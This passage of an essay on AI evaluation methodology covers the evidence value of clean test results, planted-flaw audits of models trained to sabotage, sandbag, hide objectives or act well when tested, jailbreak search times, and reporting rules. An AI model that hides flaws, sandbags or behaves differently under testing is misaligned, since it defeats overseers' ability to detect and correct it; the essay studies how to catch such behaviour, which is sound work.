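One trial comes up clean with probability 1 − q₁ if the model is unsafe and 1 − q₀ if it is safe. For n independent trials, the chances are (1 − q₁)ⁿ and (1 − q₀)ⁿ. The evidence in the clean result is the size of the logarithm of their ratio,

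n × |log₂((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))| bits,

and each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe.

Suppose a test uses a fixed list of 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public benchmark, and that an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 0.1 percent of such prompts and a safe one to 0.05 percent. The probability of a harmless answer to a single prompt is 0.999 for the unsafe model and 0.9995 for the safe one, and the base-2 logarithm of their ratio is about −0.00072. If all 520 answers are harmless, they provide about 0.38 bits of evidence that the model is safe. That would lower someone's estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe from 50 percent to 44.

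A red-teaming campaign might succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. A clean result is then one ninth as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one (0.1/0.9), so a single clean campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence and lowers the same 50 percent probability that the model is unsafe to 10 percent. The fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to match it. Kaur chose these rates as an illustration and did not measure them.

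A developer needs to report how often a campaign succeeds against safe models as well as unsafe ones. If the campaign also succeeded against 85 percent of safe models, five clean campaigns would carry only 2.92 bits, less than one campaign of the better kind. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from an attack success rate against unsafe models alone. The amount of evidence also depends on how "safe" is defined. If a safe model never gave a harmful answer, the 520 prompts would carry 0.75 bits, twice as much as before.

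### Dependent trials and very rare harms

The formula multiplies by n, so it is easy to inflate the result by counting too many trials. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. Counting each prompt as a trial would turn 3.17 bits into 317. A second trial requires somebody else to start again without the first person's notes.

Even that may not make the trials independent. Suppose a campaign misses 10 percent of unsafe models because they all have a flaw that nobody at the company knows how to look for. A second team from the same company will miss them too, so two clean campaigns will provide about 3 bits of evidence instead of 6.3. Prompts written from a few templates have a similar weakness, which the effective sample size corrects for.

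Rare harms need far more trials. The table assumes that a safe model causes harm half as often as an unsafe one.

| Harm rate in an unsafe model | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | To cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

The right-hand column would suit a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Kaur uses 100,000 trials as the most anyone could feasibly run. With that limit, a clean result can't halve the odds for a harm rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000.

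The limit is debatable. A long hacking run cost AISI $10 on average, and at that price 921,028 runs would cost about $9 million, which a frontier developer could afford. But a harm that occurs once in ten million sessions would still happen about every ten days at a million sessions a day, and the figure for it in the right-hand column would be about 92 million runs, or $920 million. Those runs would also all have to differ enough to count as independent.

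For such harms, Kaur wants developers to admit that clean tests can't settle the question and to say what other evidence they rely on. In some cases, a more sensitive grader that also counts near misses can help, because there are more events to detect and fewer trials are enough.

### Planting a flaw to see who finds it

Evaluators can estimate q₁ with positive controls, but not by testing the new model, because nobody knows whether that model is unsafe. Someone else prepares several models, plants a flaw or a dangerous ability in some, leaves the others clean, and hands them all over without saying which is which. The share of flawed models that the evaluators flag estimates q₁, and the share of clean models they flag estimates q₀. According to Kaur, developers routinely build models with known problems but almost never publish how often their tests catch those problems.

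Even an old model can serve as a control in tests of abilities. Before testing its new model, Birch could have run one known to solve 100 of its 400 hacking tasks. That model would have scored zero, and Birch would have discovered within hours that its agents couldn't save files. Experiments with hidden abilities test elicitation methods in the same way.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate a model with a hidden objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). AI agents did worse on the same model. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with tools for reading the model's internal activity succeeded 13 percent of the time, or 42 percent when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. A detection rate therefore depends on the evaluators and their tools, so a developer can't use the human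 teams' rate for a test that its agents run.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of controls, 56 models that each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and made ten guesses about the behaviour at the end of each run. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 percent.

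How the team had planted the behaviour mattered at least as much. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2 percent of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing.

Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with the models. One researcher, who does the same job in real audits, then judged all five models correctly within two hours.

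The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage when it summarized a single transcript, but the evidence disappeared when it averaged over thousands of them. The researcher found it again by spending two hours reading the transcripts with the worst scores. That reading would not have changed a count of transcripts.

The result is encouraging, but it covers only overt sabotage, since the team didn't train the saboteurs to hide. Catching three out of three is also consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 37 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at least 90 percent, an auditor would have to catch 29 flawed models in a row.

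### False alarms on clean models

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, which several of these exercises didn't measure. None of Sheshadri's 56 models was clean, and the agent had to make ten guesses about each. If the agent with the best tool raised false alarms on 10 percent of clean models, its failure to find a flaw would provide 1.1 bits of evidence that a model was clean. If it raised them on 58 percent, that failure would provide no evidence.

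The false alarm rate can be very high. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), an AI auditor looked at 36 sample outputs and was asked whether the model followed a hidden policy. It said yes in all ten runs on a flawed model and in nine of ten on a clean one, so a yes gave only about 0.15 bits of evidence that the model was flawed. But it named the right trigger, the condition that sets off the flaw, in nine of ten runs on the flawed model and never on the clean one. A named trigger is also more useful in a real audit, because evaluators can check it by running the model with and without that condition. The experiment had only one model of each kind, so these rates may not hold for others.

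*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found a similar bias. The auditor could answer that a model had no hidden quirk, but with one set of instructions it did so in only 18 percent of draws on one quirk-free model and 8 percent on another. Instead, it typically invented a vague goal of keeping users engaged. With two other sets of instructions, it gave the correct answer on the second model about half the time.

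False alarms also account for most of the evaluators' errors in the sandbagging game by Taylor and colleagues. Before the evaluators could train the models, they missed one of the two sandbagging models and flagged all three clean ones. They would have done better by flagging all five. The evaluators also missed a sandbagging model in an easier practice game with 40 person-hours, although their methods mostly worked there.

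| Exercise | Evaluators and access | Flawed models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, before training access | one team, 160 hours, prompts and internal activity | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | one person and an agent, prompts and written reasoning | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | one AI agent | 35.5% of runs | no clean models |
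| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | one AI agent | 58.0% of runs | no clean models |
| *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, yes or no | one AI auditor, sample outputs | 10 of 10 runs | 9 of 10 runs |

More access doesn't reliably raise the detection rate. Sheshadri's agent did slightly worse on the hardest models when it had tools for reading their internal activity. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had one useful prompting tool, it never used it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found that access to a model's internals matters for some audit tasks, but that for others an auditor with enough data and compute can do about as well using only the outputs. The benefit of access also varied between models, so an access rule based on one model may not suit another.

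Whether testers detect a known problem can depend on what they've been told about it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five automated techniques, all limited to prompting the models, never detected a planted loyalty, even when the auditors knew what activated it. Detection rose above zero only after the auditors learned whom the model favoured, and then only modestly. Real evaluators wouldn't have that information, so a developer that gives it to its testers is setting them an easier task than real evaluators would face.

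### Planted bugs in software

Software engineers have long graded their tests in a similar way. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program and puts one small fault in each, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to". The engineers then run their tests on every copy. If the tests fail on 800 of 1,000 copies, the mutation score is 80 percent. The artificial faults in the Java study of code coverage served the same purpose.

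The 200 surviving copies show the engineers where to add tests, which a list of hours worked can't do. Some copies survive because the change never affects what the program does. Somebody has to identify these harmless copies, and a team that wants a better score can be too quick to count a missed fault as one of them.

AI evaluators can't copy the method directly. A tool can plant a thousand software faults with little effort, and because it follows fixed rules, testers have little room to choose easy ones. A flawed AI model has to be trained, and its makers must confirm that the flaw appears when it should. An easier option for Birch is to mix known-answer transcripts, like those suggested earlier for graders, in with its real ones. That would measure how well its readers spot misconduct, but not how often its tasks provoke it.

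### Hours to the first serious failure

Evaluators can also report how long they took to first break a model's safeguards. Unlike total hours of testing, this measure ties the time spent to a result. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

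The time a jailbreak takes depends on what the attackers ask for. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's red team, which Davies leads, got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

Effort can be measured in dollars instead of days. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI attacked four models under identical conditions and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Jailbreaking either of the other two, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost less than $300.

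A long search may mean that the safeguard is strong or that the searchers are weak. Despite OpenAI's huge automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. OpenAI then dealt with the attacks AISI had reported. FAR.AI's later failure to break GPT-5.6 Sol cheaply could be due to those fixes or to a difference in skill, and we can't tell which from the published figures.

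Luck adds further uncertainty. If the chance of success stays the same from hour to hour, one search that ended after seven hours is compatible with an average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. Luck affects comparisons less. Two equally strong safeguards would produce a gap as large as ten minutes against seven hours, in that direction, only about 2 percent of the time. But the experts who took ten minutes used an attack that was already public, so they didn't have to invent one.

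A developer can lengthen the time to first failure by hiring mediocre attackers. Asking the same people to break an older safeguard that other experts broke in an hour would expose this. If they need a day, their long search on the new model isn't reassuring. Searches that find nothing should stay in the report, as "no break in 40 hours", because leaving them out makes a safeguard look weaker than it is.

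### Plants that are easy to find

Detection rates can also be inflated, mainly through the choice of which flaws to plant. Suppose Birch gives its evaluators 20 models with an obvious flaw, such as deleting files in plain view, and 20 with a subtle one. The evaluators catch 19 of the obvious flaws and 4 of the subtle ones, and wrongly flag 10 percent of clean models.

| Plants that Birch reports | Detection rate | Evidence in one clean audit |
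|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 57.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Loud flaws only | 95% | 4.2 bits |
| Quiet flaws only | 20% | 0.17 bits |

Birch could leave out the quiet flaws and claim almost four times as much evidence without improving its tests. Reports should therefore give a detection rate for each kind of planted flaw. If the developer also files the full list of planted flaws with an outsider before the exercise, it can't drop the rounds that went badly. Evaluators can reach a perfect detection rate by flagging every model, but including models with no planted flaw would expose that.

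Leaks are harder to notice. A flawed model may run more slowly, have a newer file date or produce a different error message, and an evaluator may detect these differences without meaning to cheat. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes useful precautions for a blinded test with GPT-6 Astra as the auditor. The researchers checked that each of 32 flawed models answered every call in the same form as its clean version. They also kept a record of every call the auditor made, and a program counted attempts to look inside the model or the tool instead of querying it.

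Evaluators can also get good at finding the particular problems planted in a test without getting better at finding others. Sheshadri's team released its 56 models publicly, which helps researchers but also lets a developer tune an auditing agent on those models and then report its score on them. The team set aside 12 models for developing its tools. A fair test needs planted problems that evaluators could not access until they had finished changing their methods.

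The most serious difficulty is that planted flaws may be unlike real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training on one behaviour may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops gradually and affects the whole model. Taylor and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models directly to underperform, which may have made them harder to catch than a model that reasons openly about holding back. An estimate of q₁ from any one kind of planted flaw could therefore be too high or too low for real flaws.

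### Who should make the plants

Most of these problems shrink if a third party creates the planted flaws, keeps them secret and replaces them after each exercise, since people who have seen the answers can't take the same test again. The third party should also decide how many models have no planted flaw and vary that number, so that evaluators can't work out the last verdict by counting their earlier ones.

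This arrangement has drawbacks. Planting a flaw in a developer's own model requires access to its weights, or an employee of the developer who can keep the secret from colleagues. If the planted flaw is a dangerous ability, somebody also has to guard the resulting model. New flaws may be easier or harder to find than the old ones, so a rise in the detection rate from one year to the next may not mean that the evaluators have improved. The third party could reuse a few flaws for comparison, but those would be the most likely to leak.

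A third party can only plant flaws that it can imagine. It will also struggle to imitate a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them. If the planted models show their flaws during an audit and the real model doesn't, the measured q₁ is too high and a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula suggests. A planted model that misbehaves only when it sees no sign of a test would be a better control, but its makers would need to know which signs the real model looks for.

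Blind testing also takes time from the real model. If Birch mixed its new model with four controls and its evaluators couldn't tell them apart, each model would get 384 of the 1,920 hours. Birch could instead run the controls once and repeat them only when its methods change. The evaluators would then know which model was the real one, and with a release date approaching, they might not search it as hard as the controls.

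## Choosing measures for a report or a rule

If Birch published every figure described so far, most readers wouldn't know which ones to look at, so somebody has to choose. It helps to decide, in order, what the figures are for, which measures serve that purpose, how much detail to publish, who checks the figures, and what happens when they are missing, poor or false.

### Start with the purpose

Evaluation figures can inform readers about one model, let them compare developers, or form part of a legal requirement. A measure that suits one of these purposes can do harm in another. The elicitation gap, for example, is useful to readers but makes a bad legal limit. Calendar days are easy to require, but readers learn little about a model from them.

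Comparisons need shared definitions. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Readers can rely on such a comparison only if both models faced the same tests with similar effort behind them. Comparing two companies is harder because both would have to count hours the same way, use the same list of threats and, ideally, look for the same planted flaws.

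The choice also depends on what the developer claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around a developer's safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify. To judge a claim that a model can't break into a company network, readers need the token budget, the slope of the capability curve and a log of the elicitation work. For a claim that the model doesn't tamper with its logs, they need the number of different tasks and the rate at which the evaluators catch models that do tamper. Person-hours help a little with both, mostly as a check on the other numbers.

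### What existing texts ask for

The most detailed demands on effort are in Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign it promise that their elicitation will be at least state of the art and will minimise the risk of sandbagging. They must at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and test the model with the kind of tools it will have when it is used. This sets a reference effort by modelling attackers, as AISI suggests.

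Under the Code, evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger in question. The indicative qualifications are a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published test method that other people use or have reviewed, or three years of relevant work. The standard for most other resources is "adequate". This applies to access (if appropriate, to the model's internal activity and a helpful-only version), staffing, and compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Teams must also have engineers to look for bugs and refusals that lower the scores. Such checks would have caught Birch's file-saving error.

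The 20 business days in the same list are only an example of a suitable length of time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, not a legal minimum or a count of days between access and release.

Signatories must also give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. They may skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. A company could exploit the second exception by offering terms that no qualified evaluator would accept. It would then have to allow for the extra uncertainty in its decision about risk, but the Code doesn't specify how large that allowance should be.

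SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires far less. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved, by the time it deploys the model. It doesn't have to report hours, compute or days. The bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, lawmakers dropped the testing disclosures that an earlier, broader bill would have required. Alder could comply with a truthful paragraph about its 200 tasks, if it had promised nothing more in its own safety framework.

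Two voluntary reporting standards go further. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting written tests of chemical and biological ability. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for evaluations of any kind that puts more weight on who did the work and under what conditions.

| Measure | EU Code, Appendix 3 | SB 53 | STREAM | Audit Cards |
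|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 business days, as an example | no | time to interpret results before release | time available |
| Labour | "adequate" staffing | no | no | funding |
| Compute and runs | "adequate" compute | no | number of runs | compute available |
| Testers | indicative qualifications | extent of outside involvement | who graded the answers | expertise, selection and pay |
| Elicitation | state of the art, matched to attackers | no | techniques in "sufficient detail" | part of the method |
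| Checks with known problems | no | no | no | no |

Both standards grade the reporting rather than the testing. A report can get full marks for review on an Audit Card if it states that nobody reviewed the work and justifies this. The omission in the bottom row is the most serious, because a detection rate comes closest to measuring evidence directly.

### How much detail to publish

Developers make different choices when the level of detail is up to them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard that came out after all three. For eight of its 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in full, and for another eight, at least one met it in part. No report met the other seven, which included giving full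 details of elicitation, an example question, and a concrete result that would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

A missing caveat can change what readers conclude. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, so o3 seemed no better. OpenAI said it had used a format in which the model picks one correct option, but didn't warn that this format might be too easy for a difference between the models to show. SecureBio, which makes the test, later gave both models its harder format, which requires finding every correct option, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35.

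Readers learn least about the conditions of testing. Staufer's team scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had no second figure to compare.

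A longer report won't necessarily fix this. A developer can publish a one-page table, support it with a file of results for each task, and keep transcripts and staff records for an auditor. When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent body and including that body's statement in the report. SB 53 allows redactions for trade secrets and security, but the developer must describe and justify them as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years, which lets an investigator ask for it later.

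### Who checks the figures

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) is more favourable. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and publish the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to check it. It acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its evaluation system, and it leaves open basic matters such as how detailed safety frameworks should be.

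Outside checks on developers are still weak. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists two newer laws, one that creates a voluntary tier of auditors with government credentials and one that requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to hire an auditor. A stronger system may be coming. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the proposals include independent monitors inside AI companies. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws based on transparency (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), so a method of checking that works in California could spread.

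In Europe, signatories send their reports to the EU's AI Office, which needs enough experts to judge whether resources were "adequate". The chairs who led the chapter's drafting wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Outside auditors can provide some of the missing expertise. Brundage and colleagues argue that public disclosure isn't enough on its own, because many key details have to stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. Anthropic accepts that its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company.

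### What happens on failure

Missing, poor and false figures call for different responses. If a developer doesn't report its token budget, a reviewer can assume the smallest plausible one until it does. If the budget was too small, the developer can repeat the tests or accept a larger safety margin on the score. Fines make the most sense for false figures, because fining developers for poor ones would encourage padding.

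SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A developer that worked 200 hours on an evaluation would risk a fine by reporting 2,000, but not by leaving the number out.

### Numbers or open duties

A law can require developers to disclose the figures, set a minimum, rely on ratings, or impose an open standard such as "adequate". Disclosure creates no cut-off to aim for, but it works only if customers, investors or journalists act on what they read. A minimum is easier to enforce but encourages developers to do no more than it requires. Ratings suit busy readers but hide many judgments in how they weight each measure. Open standards can cover cases nobody foresaw, but they lead to long disputes about what they mean.

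Lawyers have argued about this trade-off for decades. *The governance misspecification problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, examines rules that regulate something measurable in place of what lawmakers care about. Such a rule can catch too much, too little or both. For example, in 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers above 195 million theoretical operations per second to keep them out of foreign weapons programmes. As ordinary computers got faster, the government repeatedly raised the limit, which reached 85,000 million by the end of 2000. By then, buyers could link many cheap, unrestricted machines into a cluster more powerful than most supercomputers. The limit no longer served its purpose, but controls of this type lasted until 2006.

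A legal minimum number of person-hours could fail in the same way, and probably sooner, as agents take over the work.

Vague duties are hard to enforce. In an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is meant to ensure safe driving. Drivers can follow it and police can enforce it much more consistently than "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. AI companies' promises show the difficulty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the 12 companies it covered used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. An outsider could hardly ever prove that a company had broken such a promise.

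The two approaches work better together. A rule could require developers to test well enough to support their safety claims, and treat certain figures as evidence of whether they had. A developer that fell below a figure would have to explain why, and a regulator could still find that a developer above it had tested badly. Alder couldn't then defend two days of work by saying that testing spanned ten calendar days. The article also recommends stating the law's purpose in its text so that courts can interpret the numbers accordingly, although it reports that there is little empirical evidence on whether such clauses work.

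### Why a minimum number of days is worth keeping

Despite its faults, a minimum number of days should be part of that mix because it is easy to check. A regulator needs only two dates and the model's fingerprint. The developer also knows in advance whether it will comply.

A minimum number of days also gives testers time to deal with unexpected problems. If Birch finds its file-saving error on the eighth day of ten, it has two days to repair the tools and rerun the hacking tests. With a 20-day minimum, it would have twelve. Outside testers need this extra time even more because they start with an unfamiliar system. Developers usually write their reports on tight commercial schedules, which McCaslin and colleagues think makes mistakes more likely. One of STREAM's criteria is how long a company allowed for interpreting the results before release. A rule could reserve part of the minimum for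 interpretation, for example by requiring five working days between the last major test and the decision. A company could still meet the minimum by leaving the model idle, so the minimum can support the other measures but can't replace them.

### Composite scores and their weights

Readers who find these measures too complicated may want a single grade. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives AI developers US-style letter grades and ranks Anthropic first overall. OpenAI led in risk assessment, partly because of its broader set of evaluations. Stelling and colleagues scored each company's safety framework on 65 weighted criteria, and the totals ranged from 8 to 34 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Published grades like these can embarrass weak performers and show what is already feasible.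 Stelling's team also published its reasoning for every score, so readers who disagree with a judgement can work out how much changing it would affect the total.

A composite score for evaluation effort would be riskier. Suppose one developer scores 90 for resources and 40 for evidence, and another scores 35 and 80. The first ranks higher only if resources carry more than about 42 percent of the weight. The weights therefore determine which developer ranks higher, which gives both a reason to lobby whoever sets them.

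Developers can still game a composite score that puts most of its weight on evidence. Suppose a developer can raise its resource score by ten points with $50,000 of surplus runs, and its evidence score by ten points with $1 million of new planted models. If evidence has 90 percent of the weight and resources have 10 percent, each point on the composite costs $50,000 through surplus runs and about $111,000 through planted models. A developer that wants a better grade will buy the surplus runs first. To prevent this, the weights would have to reflect the cost of raising each measure as well as its importance, and those costs change whenever tools improve.

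A rater can cap the overall grade at the developer's lowest component score, so that a high score for resources can't make up for missing evidence. But one noisy measurement could then give a good evaluation a low grade. Publishing the component scores without adding them up would be simpler.

### Defences against padding

McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning for AI. The cars' software detected the official test and reduced emissions during it, and researchers discovered this by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Several safeguards make padding harder, though no single one would expose every form of it.

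Before testing, a developer can file a plan that lists the threats, the tasks, the number of runs, the rule for stopping and the result that would count as dangerous. It then can't quietly drop a threat or change what counts as a success. However, it can still file an unambitious plan and carry it out perfectly. Good evaluators also change their plans when they find something odd, so the rules should allow dated amendments with reasons.

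A developer can make its logs tamper-evident with the same kind of hash that fingerprints a model. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, and the developer sends the newest hash to an outsider every evening. If anyone later alters or deletes an old entry, the hashes that follow change and no longer match the outsider's copies. This method can't detect entries that were false when written, or work done on machines outside the logging system.

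Random outside audits make lying risky. If a developer saves $200,000 by padding and the fine is $1 million, it still profits on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 20 percent. Only a few frontier models come out each year, so auditing one evaluation in ten would mean hardly any audits. It would be better to sample records from every evaluation. If 5 percent of Birch's rollouts were empty, an auditor who opened 100 at random would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of the empty ones. But the auditor would learn nothing about tests that Birch should have run and didn't.

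Some measures are much harder to raise together than separately. Idle staff add hours but no traffic, and a script adds traffic but no new tasks. To keep the hours, traffic, tasks and findings consistent, a developer has to do much of the real work or fabricate several matching records. However, AI agents are making fabrication easier, and an honest team that works in an unusual way may look suspicious.

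Evaluators can also keep some tasks and planted flaws secret, but these may leak when the tests run on the developer's own servers. The EU Code bars signatories from storing or analysing outside evaluators' test runs without express permission, but the evaluators may struggle to confirm that signatories comply. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to challenge an unfair result, so a third party should be able to inspect the secret tests when a result is disputed.

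All these measures need regular revision as models and tools change. The Code's chairs suggested a review about every two years, which is a long time in AI. But more frequent revision makes it harder to compare figures from year to year, and agencies often treat mandatory reviews as a formality. A review would be more substantive if the agency had to repeat a few evaluations with much greater effort and check whether the reported measures had predicted which of the original evaluations missed something.

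### Two reports side by side

Two hypothetical developers, Cedar and Elm, report all the measures for their new models. A rule requires stronger safeguards for any model that can solve half of a standard set of 60 hacking tasks when given up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Both companies say that their models fall below that threshold and that they found no sign of hidden sabotage.

| | Cedar | Elm |
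|---|---|---|
| Working days | 40 | 20 |
| Person-hours | 6,400 | 1,500 |
| Testers (median hours each) | 300 (1) | 18 (80) |
| Rollouts | 60,000 on 120 tasks | 5,000 on 500 tasks |
| Token budget per attempt | 5 million | 20 million |
| Threats tested | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Threats tested with more than written questions | 3 | 9 |
| Score on the hacking tasks | 35% | 37% |
| Gain per tenfold increase in tokens, at the cap | 18 points | 0.6 points |
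| Reported elicitation gap | 0 points | 9 points, now included in the score |
| Planted flaws caught | 5 of 5 | 24 of 30 |
| Clean models flagged | none included | 3 of 30 |

Cedar spent twice as many days as Elm, over four times as many hours and up to three times as many tokens. It also tested more threats, and its model has a lower hacking score, so Cedar would look like the more careful company in a press release.

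A reviewer would start with the hacking claim, because the rule depends on it. Cedar's curve is still climbing steeply at 5 million tokens. If that slope continues, the score will be about 53 percent at 50 million, which is above the threshold. Elm's curve is nearly flat at 20 million, and its score already includes the 9 points that better tools and fine-tuning added. Cedar's gap may be zero only because Cedar didn't look for one.

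The rollout counts also overstate the amount of evidence. If runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, Cedar's 60,000 runs provide about as much evidence about tasks in general as 240 independent runs, and Elm's 5,000 provide about as much as 910.

For hidden sabotage, Cedar caught all five flawed models, which is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 55 percent. Its test included no clean models, so the reviewer can't calculate how much evidence its clean result provides. Elm caught 80 percent of the flawed models and flagged 10 percent of the clean ones, so its clean result provides about 2.2 bits of evidence. Someone who started with a 50 percent estimate of the chance of a hidden flaw would lower it to about 18 percent.

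The reviewer would then ask Cedar for:

- a new run of the 60 hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, with an outside team choosing the tools
- the log of elicitation attempts, including failures
- the results and error messages for each task
- time sheets and access logs for the same dates.

Elm would have to supply the list of planted flaws, the log behind its 9-point gain, and its reasons for leaving six threats untested. The reviewer would also read a random sample of transcripts from each company.

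Suppose the new run gives Cedar's model a score of 54 percent, so Cedar must now adopt the stronger safeguards. At AISI's average cost of about $10 per attempt, ten attempts at each task would cost about $6,000, which is very little compared with the cost of 6,400 hours of labour. Suppose Cedar's time sheets also list 4,000 of those hours under "model quality", with no matching work on the safety tests. The remaining 2,400 hours still exceed Elm's total, but the reviewer would refer the 4,000-hour difference to whoever investigates false statements.

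Elm's records show that its evaluators caught all 20 obvious planted flaws but only four of the ten subtle ones. Its clean result is therefore only about 0.6 bits of evidence against a subtle flaw, enough to lower the probability of one from 50 to 40 percent. Elm also admits that it skipped two biological threats because it had no specialist. The reviewer could accept its hacking result, require an outside group to test the two biological threats before release, and ask Elm to limit what the model can do unsupervised until its evaluators get better at finding subtle sabotage.
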